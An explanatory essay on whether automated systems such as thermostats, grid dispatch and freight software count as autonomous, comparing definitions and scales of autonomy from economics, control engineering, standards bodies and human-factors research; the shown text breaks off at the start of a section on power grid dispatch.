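# Automation or Autonomy? Machine Control of Power Grids, Supply Chains, Factories and Chip Design

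## The claim that the economy already runs itself

Automation is the use of machines to carry out a task using a procedure and goal that people set beforehand. It spread beyond the assembly line long ago. Software now decides every few minutes how much electricity each power station should produce. It also orders stock for shops and warehouses, keeps refineries at the right temperature and pressure, and lays out the circuits of computer chips, mostly without a person approving each step. Autonomy is a looser and more disputed term that refers to a system's independence from people. An automated system may have a lot of independence or hardly any. Engineers, economists and lawyers disagree about how much independence, and which kind, makes a system autonomous, so they also disagree about whether such machines already amount to autonomous artificial intelligence.

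The most sweeping answer is that the whole economy already runs itself. The best-known version of this claim is in *The second economy* by W. Brian Arthur (2011), an economist long associated with the Santa Fe Institute, a centre for the study of complex systems. Arthur argued that business processes people once carried out among themselves had moved into a network of computers, which had become an economy of its own beneath the physical one. He called it vast, silent, connected, unseen and autonomous. By "autonomous" he meant that human beings may design the second economy "but are not directly involved in running it".

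One of his two opening examples is freight. Around 1990, when goods passed through the port of Rotterdam into central Europe, people with clipboards registered the arrival, checked the manifest, filled in forms and telephoned ahead. By 2011, the goods went through a gate that read their radio tags. Servers passed the details to the shipper, the depots and the destinations along the route, and software dispatched the load and rerouted it where that helped. The other example is airport check-in. When a traveller inserts a card, computers check flight status, travel history, security lists and seating, and the boarding pass comes out three or four seconds later, with no person involved in the checks.

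Arthur thought the second economy was already running "an awful lot of the economy". He listed digital processes that track sales and inventory, move goods, execute trades and banking operations, control manufacturing equipment, make design calculations, bill clients and navigate aircraft. He also included processes that help architects design buildings, help doctors diagnose patients and guide keyhole surgery. These last three do not fit his definition well, because an architect using a design program and a surgeon holding an instrument are directly involved in running the process, however much the software contributes.

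Arthur claimed that the network had a kind of intelligence as well as independence. Biologists, he wrote, call an organism intelligent if it senses something, changes its internal state and reacts appropriately. An *E. coli* bacterium, which has no brain, does this when it swims toward a higher concentration of glucose. Arthur saw the same pattern when a truck passes a sensor and sets off a good deal of recomputation, followed by a suitable physical action. He described the network as a neural layer for the economy, but said he had no interest in conscious machines. He deliberately chose an undemanding definition of intelligence, which makes the comparison hard to refute but limits what can be concluded from it.

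### How large is the second economy?

Arthur made what he called a very rough estimate of the second economy's size. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) had grown by 2.5 to 3 percent a year since 1995, and he cited studies that credited 65 to 100 percent of this growth to digitisation. He therefore assumed that digitisation would raise productivity by 2.4 percent a year in the long run. With a constant labour force, output would grow at the same rate and double in about thirty years (1.024 to the power of 30 is 2.04), so output in 2025 would be twice that of 1995. Arthur counted the whole increase as the second economy, and so concluded that the second economy would be as large in 2025 as the physical economy was in 1995.

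The result is sensitive to the inputs, as Arthur partly conceded. The low ends of his two ranges give growth of 1.6 percent a year and the high ends give 3 percent. Over thirty years, those rates yield a second economy 0.6 to 1.4 times the size of the 1995 economy. The trend did not hold either. An earlier table from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) shows productivity growing by 2.7 percent a year from 2001 to 2007. According to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), growth fell to 1.5 percent a year between late 2007 and late 2019 and has run at 2.2 percent since. For most of the period, then, productivity growth from all causes was lower than the growth Arthur had attributed to digitisation alone.

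The official growth accounts from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, BEA (2026), allow a more direct check. The whole economy grew by 2.33 percent a year from 1997 to 2024. Computers and communications equipment contributed 0.22 points of that and software 0.20. Efficiency gains within the industries that make electronics, software and online services add roughly another 0.3. The total is a little over 0.7 points a year, which would compound over thirty years to about a quarter of the 1995 economy. This is an undercount because it omits any efficiency gains in the shops and banks that use computers, but it is well below 2.4.

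Arthur has a reply, though he made it in another context. He wrote in *Where is technology taking the economy?* (2017) that GDP counts goods and services at their prices, and many digital services have no price. When free email replaces paid post, measured output falls. He imagined an economy in which autonomous processes supply everything at no cost, so that GDP would be zero even though people lacked nothing. The point is fair, but it counts equally against his own estimate, which he had based on productivity statistics.

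Arthur's figure has a more basic problem, which better statistics would not fix. It estimates the extra output that digital technology brings, but he did not estimate how much of that output comes from processes that nobody is running. A spreadsheet that lets an accountant do twice the work, for example, raises productivity and so adds to Arthur's total, even though the accountant runs the spreadsheet all day.

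By 2017 he cared less about size. He divided the digital revolution into three stages of about twenty years each: cheap processors in the 1970s and 1980s, networks in the 1990s and 2000s, and then cheap sensors, whose data could be used to train algorithms to recognise a face, a spoken sentence or a likely borrower. Businesses could now draw on outside sources for judgement that used to come from their employees, and he called this external intelligence. His example is a Chinese phone app that lets people borrow money while shopping. It identifies the customer by voice, checks their bank accounts, credit history and social-media profile, and offers a loan within seconds.

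Arthur also argued in 2017 that such intelligence needs no central controller, because appropriate action can emerge from many devices exchanging signals, as it might in driverless traffic. That makes autonomy a property of the whole system, which is a separate argument with its own difficulties. Arthur was most interested in a political conclusion. Dividing total US household income of 8.495 trillion dollars among 116 million households would give each about 73,000 dollars, so production was sufficient and the open problem was how people without jobs would get a share of it. He now presents the two essays together on a page of his website titled *The Autonomous Economy*, which takes its adjective from the earlier bracket.

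### A thermostat, part by part

Whether the economy is already autonomous depends on what counts as running a system. A household thermostat illustrates nearly all the elements of that question.

The basic principle of automation is feedback control, which means measuring a result, comparing it with a target and correcting the difference. *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, a Pearson textbook chapter, gives the example of a home thermostat on a cold morning. It is 50°F outside and the thermostat is set to 55. At six o'clock the target, or setpoint, rises to 65. The sensor reads the room temperature, the controller subtracts the reading from the setpoint, and it opens the gas valve because the room is too cold. The furnace supplies heat faster than the house loses it. The temperature climbs a little past 65 and the valve closes, then the house cools to a little below 65 and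 the valve opens again, even if everyone is asleep.

A rule this simple can handle events its designer never foresaw, as the chapter's cruise control example shows. Suppose a controller sets the throttle from the desired speed alone, 65 mph, without reading the speedometer. On a hill with a 1 percent grade, the car loses 5 mph. If the controller instead also opens the throttle by ten degrees for every mph of shortfall, and each degree adds 10 mph, the loop multiplies any error by 100. This reduces the effect of the hill by a factor of 101, to about 0.05 mph, and the engineer did not need to know where the hills were. Feedback therefore gives a machine real independence from its designer's foresight without any learning.

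A feedback controller corrects only what it measures. If a thermostat is near a fire in the living room, someone in the study can be cold while the controller registers no error.

More elaborate heating systems have an objective, which is the quantity a system is built to make as large or as small as possible. An optimiser is software that searches for the best decision under a stated objective and stated limits. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026), a simulation study, uses one that plans the heating twelve hours ahead with a model of the building, carries out the first step, takes a new measurement and plans again. In simplified form, it minimises a cost

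$$J = w_T \sum (T - T_{ref})^2 + w_Q \sum Q^2$$

where T is the room temperature, T_ref the desired temperature and Q the heating power. The two weights, w_T and w_Q, fix how much each term matters. In one simulation the researchers set the weight on heating power to 1 and the weight on temperature to 0. Taken alone, that cost is lowest when the heating never comes on, so only a separate limit on temperature could keep anyone warm. In another simulation they reversed the weights, and fuel ceased to count. The optimiser works out every heating decision in both cases. The trade-off between warmth and fuel comes from whoever typed in the weights.

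A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or simulation, rather than from engineers writing it out. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) ran an optimiser and a learned controller for a month each in the same occupied house in Indiana. Both adjusted the setpoint of a heat pump's thermostat. Compared with a constant setpoint, the optimiser saved 18.1 percent of the energy (margin of error 4.4 to 30.9 percent) and the learned controller 20.9 percent (2.6 to 38.3 percent). These margins are too wide to show which saves more. The learned controller kept the house cooler and drew three complaints from the occupants. The team estimated that it would need two days of control work in a new house, compared with five for the optimiser.

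The source of the learned controller's objective in that trial bears on autonomy more than the savings do. The controller learned its reward function, the score it is trained to maximise, with little guidance from the user, so part of the objective came from data. Some household thermostats already do something similar when they infer the preferred temperature from when occupants come and go. People still decided to balance warmth against energy use, but "people set the goal" describes these devices less exactly than it describes a dial on the wall. Mulayim and colleagues themselves call the boundary between the two methods blurry.

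The operator is the person or organisation responsible for a running system and entitled to intervene in it. An override occurs when a person changes, blocks or replaces a decision the machine has made. In most homes the householder is the operator, but some electricity companies run schemes in which the company changes the setpoints of participating homes when power is short. The householder can change the setpoint back but forfeits the payment for taking part. *Motivations and Actions of Human-Building Interactions from Environmental Momentary Assessments* (Pathak, Kang and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2017 figure from the consultancy Navigant that up to 30 percent of households do this.

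Pathak and colleagues then asked volunteers in 20 homes in Colorado and Massachusetts why they had adjusted a thermostat, a window, a fan or their clothing. Of 220 replies, 118 were just about being too hot or too cold. Almost half gave at least one other kind of reason, such as a routine, a video call they wanted to hear, or their wife. The sample is small, but the results suggest that occupants would still override an optimiser with a flawless model of comfort, because its objective leaves out some of their reasons.

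### What the definition lets in

An ordinary thermostat is autonomous by Arthur's wording, because people designed it but are not directly involved in running it. It also meets the bacterium test, since it senses the temperature, switches its internal state and reacts appropriately. This resemblance is not a coincidence, as FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to another control textbook, lists thermostats among the early examples of feedback and adds that feedback occurs throughout biological systems.

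Franklin and Graesser (1996) had run into the same result fifteen years before Arthur wrote. *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it, and acts on it over time in pursuit of its own agenda, so as to affect what it senses later. They observed that a thermostat and a bacterium both satisfy this definition, and admitted that the class was too large to be useful as it stood. The definition does exclude a payroll program, because its output does not normally change its later input and because it runs once and stops. Billing clients, which is on Arthur's list, looks much like payroll, so a billing program can be part of Arthur's autonomous economy without being an agent by Franklin and Graesser's definition.

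If autonomy means only that nobody is directly involved in running a process, Arthur was right in 2011, but quite a few boilers were also autonomous long before then. He did not define "directly", so it is unclear whether a technician who watches a screen all night and intervenes twice a year is running the system. Researchers have proposed stricter definitions that deal with such cases, and a claim of autonomy would have to meet something like them to be news about artificial intelligence.

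Such a claim would need evidence that the system does more than pursue a target somebody gave it. The loan app chooses an offer in seconds, but a lender presumably decided what counts as a good loan. The claim would also need evidence that the system can handle conditions nobody prepared it for, beyond the hills and cold mornings that a fixed rule already handles. A lack of human intervention would not be enough, because people may leave a machine alone while keeping control of it. If up to 30 percent of households override the electricity company, at least 70 percent leave the thermostat alone, perhaps out of consent or indifference, but they can all still change the setting.

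Finally, the process would have to keep going when people withdraw, and a strike at Rotterdam, the port in Arthur's own example, tested this. In October 2025 the port's lashers, who secure containers on ships and release them, stopped work to demand higher pay. Their union told Bloomberg that the entire port was at a standstill, but Bloomberg's *Strikes Worsen Shipping Congestion at Europe’s Two Biggest Ports* (2025) describes a narrower effect, mainly on the container terminals. The international transport workers' federation, ITF (2025), put the number of strikers at 700. Arthur had allowed for such physical work, remarking that someone still has to put the luggage on the belt. The software he described had replaced the clipboards and telephone calls, but moving containers still depended on the lashers.

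## How researchers separate automation from autonomy

Arthur calls a process autonomous if people are not directly involved in running it. Researchers who build and study machines define autonomy differently, and they disagree with each other. Some rank machines by how much of a decision people leave to them. Others ask where a machine's behaviour came from, whether the machine could change its own goal, or whether it would have behaved differently if its actions had had different effects. The thermostat is a useful test of all these definitions, because a definition that groups it with a self-driving car has probably left something out.

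### Scales

The best-known scale came out of work on underwater robots. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control vehicles and mechanical arms under the sea from a distance. They did not think engineers could yet build a robot that would do such work alone, so they set out the ways in which a person and a computer might share a decision. Most later authors know the result as a list of ten levels, which Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reproduces in a version from 2000. Slightly simplified, it runs:

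| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
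| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts without regard to the person |

The scale measures how much of a decision people hand over, regardless of how hard the decision is. A living-room thermostat opens the gas valve without offering alternatives, waiting for approval or sending a message, so for that decision it belongs at level 8 or higher. A program that worked out a schedule for every power station in a country and then waited for an engineer's approval would be at level 5.

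Sheridan and Verplank limited their claim more carefully than the short list suggests. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) points out that the original table ran to three pages and that its title restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step". One column gave the person's part, such as asking for options or approving an action, another gave the computer's part, and arrows showed which step depended on which. The short list dropped the person's column. Later researchers applied the list to whole vehicles and missions, and Sheridan remarked that people had taken the levels "more seriously than were expected".

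Johnson and colleagues consider a machine at about level 6, which lists the options, selects one, warns the person in time to stop it, and acts. A machine at that level is classed as semi-autonomous. But it could also be called fully autonomous, because it performs every part of the task itself, or not autonomous at all, because it does so entirely at a person's direction. They also doubt that the levels are in the right order. If a computer narrows the options to a few and the person cannot find out what it discarded, the computer has already made most of the decision, even though the choice seems to remain with the person.

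One problem with rating a system's automation by a single number is that the number has to cover several kinds of work. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore rates four functions separately: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system in airliners, automates these functions to different degrees. It tracks nearby aircraft and calculates whether they are converging without any help from the pilots, and it recommends a climb or a descent, but the pilots fly the manoeuvre. A single rating would have to average complete automation of the tracking with almost no automation of the flying.

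Even four ratings of what a machine does leave out authority, including whose instruction a crew should obey when the machine and a human controller disagree. Boy (2020), in *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution over the Last 40 Years*, describes how authority moved from controllers on the ground to TCAS, an onboard collision-avoidance system. He attributes the 2002 mid-air collision over Überlingen, Germany, to wrong use of TCAS. One crew had followed a controller's order to descend although TCAS had instructed it to climb.

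Despite these difficulties, researchers still propose scales of autonomy. Baker and Phillips (2025), in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, compare schemes for cars, aircraft, drones, surgical robots, factories and telecommunications networks, then add six levels of their own. At level 0, the only thing a spacecraft can do by itself is switch to a safe mode when something goes wrong. At level 3, it handles faults without asking the ground but submits its mission plans for approval. At level 5, it also sets the mission's parameters, and people check on it occasionally. Baker and Phillips reasonably recommend such levels for communicating with lawmakers and the public. But they concede that none of the schemes, including their own, explicitly accounts for the complexity of the system, its surroundings or its task, so a factory cell that repeats one movement unattended for a month could rank as high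 as a probe exploring a moon.

Researchers now also rank the autonomy of language-model agents, which are large language models that are given a goal and tools and choose their own steps. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission at every step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much the model controls what the program does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next, and at the highest, the model writes and runs new code. The same agent can rank differently on the two scales. An agent that writes its own code but runs each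 command only after a person approves it is near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but well below the top of Feng and colleagues' scale.

In a glossary for new kinds of aviation, the British standards body BSI (2024) takes the idea furthest by defining autonomy itself as a scale of human oversight and control. By that definition, even a hand-held drill has a very low level of autonomy, so the word no longer separates one class of machine from another.

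### Fixed rules and unforeseen conditions

A machine may need no supervision because its job is trivial or because it can handle a difficult job on its own. A scale of oversight cannot distinguish these cases, so other researchers have looked at where the machine's behaviour comes from.

Hager, Rus and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Science of Autonomy for Physical Systems*, define automation as a process that follows rules people fixed in advance to produce a predetermined result for every input they anticipated. The rules may differ between products, as on a line that makes several models. Engineers can test such a system against all its inputs, or at least a representative set. A system is autonomous if it achieves a given goal without human input in conditions for which nobody wrote, or could have written, explicit rules. People still set the goal and limit how the system may pursue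 it. An autonomous tractor tills a field while avoiding ditches and fences, and an autonomous bricklaying machine builds walls from various materials while following the building code. Hager and colleagues also require the system to detect when its goal conflicts with the rules that bind it and to fail gracefully, a requirement most other definitions lack.

The word "anticipated" is hard to apply because it depends on how broadly one describes what the designers had in mind. Cruise control follows a rule fixed in advance, yet it holds its speed on hills the engineer never saw. One could say that the engineer anticipated hills in general, but by that standard the developers of a self-driving car anticipated pedestrians in general. The difference between the two is one of degree. Cruise control can correct for any hill using only the car's speed, whereas a self-driving car needs more than one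 measurement to respond to pedestrians.

The remark about testing is easier to apply. If engineers can list the kinds of input a system receives and check the output for each, the system is automated, even if its vendor calls it autonomous. A learned controller is harder to classify because its behaviour is as fixed as the thermostat's once training stops, but nobody wrote the rule, and it may have far too many possible inputs to test.

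Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, avoids the designer's state of mind by looking at what the software does. He compares a thermostat, an automatic train shuttle, a chess robot, a football-playing robot and a self-driving car, and identifies five functions:

- perception, or interpreting what the sensors deliver;
- reflection, his term for building and updating a model of the surroundings;
- goal management, or choosing the most suitable of several possible goals;
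- planning how to reach the chosen goal;
- self-adaptation, or adjusting its own behaviour through learning and reasoning.

The thermostat performs none of these. It switches on and off at two fixed temperatures, its readings need no interpretation, and its goals never change. The chess robot has to recognise the pieces in a camera image and choose a strategy to suit the position. The football robot has to do similar work under time pressure while the other players move. Sifakis considers the car the hardest case because the number of vehicles and obstacles around it changes unpredictably and traffic rules are hard to formalise.

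A system's level of autonomy depends on which of the five functions software performs and which people perform. Sifakis gives the example of programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run production machinery. They automate production, but qualified staff supervise and coordinate it, so the autonomy in the plant comes from the staff. He also insists that autonomy depends on the functions a system performs, not the techniques it uses. Machine learning can supply only a small part of what an autonomous system needs, and on this view using it does not by itself make a product autonomous.

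However, his threshold is low, since he writes that an autonomous agent uses at least one of the five functions. If using one is also sufficient, then the heating optimiser that plans twelve hours ahead with a model of the building is autonomous, even though a person set both its weights. His case against calling the thermostat autonomous also relies on describing its surroundings as fully observable and controllable, but a room no longer fits that description when somebody opens a window.

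### Ability and permission

A machine may be able to do a job alone and still not be free to do it. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) therefore distinguish two kinds of independence, neither of which implies the other. Self-sufficiency is the ability to take care of oneself. French speakers call a person who can live alone *autonome* in this sense. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control, as in an autonomous region.

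NASA did not let its early Mars rovers use their capabilities fully. The consequences of failure would have been so serious that a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, which means leaving a machine free to act in a situation beyond its abilities. A home thermostat's abilities are also separate from its freedom to act. If a household joins an electricity company's scheme, its thermostat remains as self-sufficient as before, but the company can now direct it.

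They advise designers to increase a machine's freedom only as its abilities grow, and they warn that even a good match between the two can cause problems. David Woods, one of the team, calls capable machines "strong silent automation" when they give people no signal of what they are doing or will do next. People cannot work with such a machine, or step in at the right moment, however well it performs.

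Bradshaw and colleagues also make seven objections to scales. Three repeat points from *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, which some of the same people wrote: scales lump together different kinds of work, the levels are not consistently in order, and autonomy depends on context. They add that scales encourage people to treat simultaneous activities as a sequence, do nothing to make machines usable or understandable, offer little help with teamwork, and give designers too little guidance. A Defense Science Board task force had also advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over levels. It argued that a mission consists of many changing functions, some of them running at once, and that people and computers can share each one differently at different moments.

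These are strong objections to using a scale as a plan for building things, but they are weaker against using one to describe a single decision, which is all Sheridan and Verplank proposed.

Bradshaw and colleagues credit a thermostat with "an admirable degree" of both self-sufficiency and self-directedness within its narrow task, at least until it loses its calibration. It could not serve as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. The researchers apply the same reasoning to people, noting that a Navy SEAL seems highly autonomous until one looks at how much he depends on his team.

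Johnson and colleagues had made a similar point with the cars in the Urban Challenge, a driverless race held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Some entries could follow a road but not handle traffic, so one might call them semi-autonomous. But if the task is only to follow an empty road, the same cars are fully autonomous, as almost any machine would be if its task were made small enough.

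A claim that a system is autonomous is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the task and the conditions. The two dimensions help describe a machine's position, but they set no threshold for calling it autonomous.

### Changing the goal

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC set a very high threshold for autonomy. Their *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022) defines an autonomous system as one "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. An automated system works without human intervention under specified conditions, and a heteronomous system operates under the constraint of outside intervention, control or oversight. By these definitions, a thermostat is automated, and so is nearly everything on Arthur's list, since a program that dispatches freight does not choose a new use or goal for itself.

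ISO/IEC also define an AI system as one that generates outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This leaves little room for an autonomous AI system, because a system that replaced its objectives would no longer be working to human-defined ones, unless people had given it the broader objective of choosing its own. Perhaps for this reason, the standard describes an AI agent as an automated entity rather than an autonomous one.

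It can be hard to say whether a system has changed its goal, because the answer depends on what counts as the goal. For example, a thermostat might infer its own setpoint. If its goal is 68°F, it changes that goal without being asked and could be autonomous by the standard's wording. If its goal is whatever temperature the household prefers, it has only revised its estimate of that preference. The learned controller in the Indiana house raises the same problem.

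The categories also leave a gap. Suppose a space probe has lost contact with Earth and is still carrying out its original orders. It is not autonomous, because it cannot change its goal, but it is also hard to call heteronomous, because nobody can reach it.

bidt's *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from a Bavarian research institute for digital transformation, objects that the ISO/IEC definition contradicts several others. The German engineering academy acatech calls a system autonomous if it achieves a predetermined goal independently, in a way that suits the situation, without human control or detailed programming. The US standards institute, NIST, likewise refers to goals that human operators or other systems assign. A driverless taxi that never questions the passenger's destination can be autonomous for acatech and NIST but is only automated for ISO/IEC. The disagreement is therefore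 partly about words, and anyone who reports that a system "is autonomous" without naming a definition may be making either a modest claim or an extraordinary one.

The car industry's standard-setters have tried to drop the word "autonomous". SAE International, an association of engineers, publishes J3016, which defines the six levels of driving automation. According to ANSI (2018), the American standards institute, J3016 deprecates "autonomous vehicles" because even a highly independent vehicle will depend on communication and cooperation with outside entities. An interviewee in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2022), an SAE magazine, said the word also suggests something close to self-governance.

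The advice has had limited success. Sifakis reprints the levels under the heading "autonomy levels", although Baker and Phillips note that SAE's own chart does not contain the word "autonomy". By the same reasoning, if relying on outside communication rules out autonomy, no power grid or automatic purchasing system could be autonomous either.

### Would it have acted differently?

A definition based on goals requires a way to tell whether a machine has a goal and what it is, which tests of agency are meant to provide. Franklin and Graesser accepted the thermostat as an agent at the low end of a very broad class, but this did not explain how the other agents in that class differ from it.

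In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physics, from its design, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and desires and will act sensibly on them. He called the third method the intentional stance, and anything it predicts reliably is an intentional system. The method works on a thermostat, which "believes" that the room is cold and "wants" it warmer, but it saves no effort, because the design can be explained in a sentence. Hardly anyone could predict a good chess program's next move from its code, and assuming that the program is trying to win works much better. Dennett saw no sharp boundary between the two cases, so his test is a poor way to draw one. The result also seems to depend on the observer, since an engineer who knows the code needs the assumption less than an opponent does.

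*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition meant to be tested by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A system with a goal behaves as it does because of the effects, so different effects should lead to different behaviour. To test this, an experimenter changes the link between action and outcome and checks whether the system's rule for acting also changes, since reacting to new circumstances is not enough to make a system an agent.

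Suppose somebody replaces the furnace with an air conditioner on the same switch, so that "on" cools the room by 4 degrees an hour instead of warming it by 4 (ignoring heat that passes through the walls). The thermostat's target is 65°F and the room is at 61, so it switches on. The room falls to 57 after an hour and 53 after two, with the thermostat still on. The thermostat reads the temperature correctly throughout, but it fails the test because its rule, "on when cold", stays the same even though it now makes things worse.

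Kenton and colleagues use much the same example, but add that the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known about the cooler. The thermostat and its design process together therefore pass the test.

A different controller stores an estimate of how much an hour of "on" changes the temperature, and picks the setting it predicts will bring the room closest to 65 degrees. Every night its software recalculates the estimate from that day's readings. The estimate starts at +4. When the room is at 61, the controller predicts 65 for "on" and 61 for "off", so it switches the cooler on, and for the rest of that day it does no better than the thermostat. Overnight the estimate becomes −4. The next time the room is at 61, the controller predicts 57 for "on" and leaves the cooler off. When the room is at 69 on a warm afternoon, it predicts 65 for "on" and switches the cooler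 on. Its rule reversed because the effect of its action reversed, so the controller and its nightly retraining together pass the test.

If the engineers stop retraining it, the same controller fails, however much it learned before. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a high score. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished controller.

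This test is more exact than Dennett's, but its result depends on how long the observer waits and what they count as part of the system. The retrained controller fails the test if observed for only an hour but passes if observed again the next morning. Over several years, most products on the market would pass if the manufacturer's engineers were counted as part of the system. A system can also pass while a person sets its goal. The retrained controller changed its whole way of working but still aimed at 65 degrees because a person had chosen that target, so it is an agent by Kenton's definition but far from autonomous by ISO/IEC's.

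### What automation leaves for people

Most of these definitions are based on what the machine can do, but Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, started with the work left to people. A psychologist at University College London, she was mainly concerned with process plants where automatic control handles normal running and an operator is supposed to take over when something goes wrong. She argued that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be.

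She begins with the designer, who may see operators as unreliable and want to remove them. But designers make errors too, and they leave the operator with whatever they could not think how to automate. The remaining tasks can be an arbitrary collection, with little support for carrying them out. The main ones are monitoring the machine and taking over from it.

Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Bainbridge wrote that an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one after a long period of watching a machine. Operators have to take over when something is already wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. They also need to know the plant's current state. Manual operators would arrive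 a quarter or half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to act quickly in an emergency doesn't have time to do that.

Monitoring is no easier, because even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display attentively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Plants therefore install alarms, but someone must then notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

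Bainbridge thought it more serious that operators cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the computer is there to make those decisions better than they can. At most, an operator can judge whether the results look acceptable, which she called an impossible task. The controller may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

Her last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get almost no practice on the job. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later paper that applies her method to her own field, summarises an irony in her sense as a solution that expands the problem.

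Later evidence only partly supports her. Gawron describes a study of 110 professional pilots in which instructors rated simulated flights, and those who used automation were weaker at manual flying. Another study tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their manual control had held up well, but that they had become worse at mental tasks such as navigating without the flight computer and recognising failures. In a third, 18 pilots reported that 21 percent of their thoughts were unrelated to the task when a flight went to plan, compared with 7 percent when it did not. The samples are small, but the results suggest that knowledge and attention decline sooner than manual skill.

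Bainbridge's argument also affects how to interpret override records. If operators rarely correct a machine, it may be working well, or they may no longer be able to tell whether it is, and the number of overrides alone is not enough to determine which.

Speed also matters. Boy describes four layers of control in aviation. The autopilot corrects the aircraft's speed and heading within about half a second, while guidance works on a timescale of about fifteen seconds, navigation one minute, and air traffic management about ten minutes. A person has a fair chance of catching an error in air traffic management, but can only set the autopilot's targets and watch the result. Bainbridge thought that failures that develop in seconds, as in some nuclear reactors, required a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, Bainbridge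 thought nobody should build the plant.

If a machine runs only because people watch it, maintain it and occasionally rescue it, perhaps it is not independent at all. Bainbridge quotes earlier researchers who wrote that even electric power networks need people for supervision, adjustment, maintenance, expansion and improvement, so automated systems "still are man-machine systems". The usual name for such a combination is a socio-technical system, meaning machines, people, rules and organisations that produce a result together and that researchers have to study together.

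The technical crew of a transoceanic airliner shrank from five people in the 1950s to two today, Boy recounts, as new equipment replaced the radio navigator, the navigator and the flight engineer. The pilots' work also changed, from controlling the flight path to managing the systems that control it, and some authority moved between the ground and the cockpit. The aircraft still depends on the pilots' work, so the smaller crew does not by itself show that the aircraft has become more independent.

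A system defined to include everyone the machine depends on can never be independent of people, so this argument risks proving too much. Lodwich (2016), in *Differences between Industrial Models of Autonomy and Systemic Models of Autonomy*, an openly opinionated paper, shows how much the choice of boundary matters. Lodwich defines autonomy as a system's ability to maintain its own structure in a changing environment. A vacuum cleaner has no autonomy because it wears out. But vacuum cleaners together with the people who find them useful, and so keep making more, do persist, so the combination is autonomous. Lodwich accepts that a rock also has some autonomy by this definition.

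This definition can't identify artificial intelligence, because even rocks meet it. But it does address whether a machine would still be working some time after everyone had left, which the other definitions mostly leave out.

### Five questions

These definitions measure different things, and a system can rank high on one and low on another. Combining them into a single score would repeat the faults of the scales. It is more informative to ask five separate questions about each system and to state the task and period the answers cover.

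1. Who sets the goal? This question comes from ISO/IEC's definition. A person may type in a setpoint, choose the weights in an optimiser's cost, or leave the system to infer a target from data. Only a system that can replace its goal without outside control is autonomous by that standard.

2. How much of the behaviour did people fix beforehand? Hager and colleagues supply the contrast between rules written in advance and a goal pursued without them, and Sifakis's five functions show which parts of the work the software does. Kenton's test adds a check: if the system's actions began to have different effects, would its rule change, and would that happen without an engineer?

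3. How wide is the range of situations and actions? This also starts from Hager and colleagues, who require an autonomous system to cope with unanticipated conditions. It is necessary because, as Johnson and colleagues observed, almost any machine looks fully autonomous within a small enough task, and because the usual levels leave out complexity.

4. Can people see what the system is doing and correct it in time? Sheridan and Verplank's levels record who approves, who can veto and who gets told. Self-directedness, from Bradshaw and colleagues, covers whether anyone has the right to intervene. Bainbridge is the reason for asking whether people can do so in practice, since an operator with a stop button may lack the time, the information or the skill to use it well.

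5. Can it keep going without people? This is self-sufficiency in Bradshaw and colleagues' sense, extended over time by Lodwich's idea of a system that maintains itself. The answer has to include maintenance, fuel and spare parts as well as decisions. A thermostat may run all winter without anyone touching it, but only while somebody supplies the gas.

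## Power grid dispatch and the people who correct it

A power grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation has to match demand second by second. When generation falls short, turbines slow down and the frequency of the current drops below its target, 60 cycles per second in North America. No group of people could keep hundreds of power stations in balance by hand, and software has done much of this balancing for decades. Grid operators publish records of how often their staff change the software's decisions, so outsiders can check how independently it runs.

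### Four layers of control

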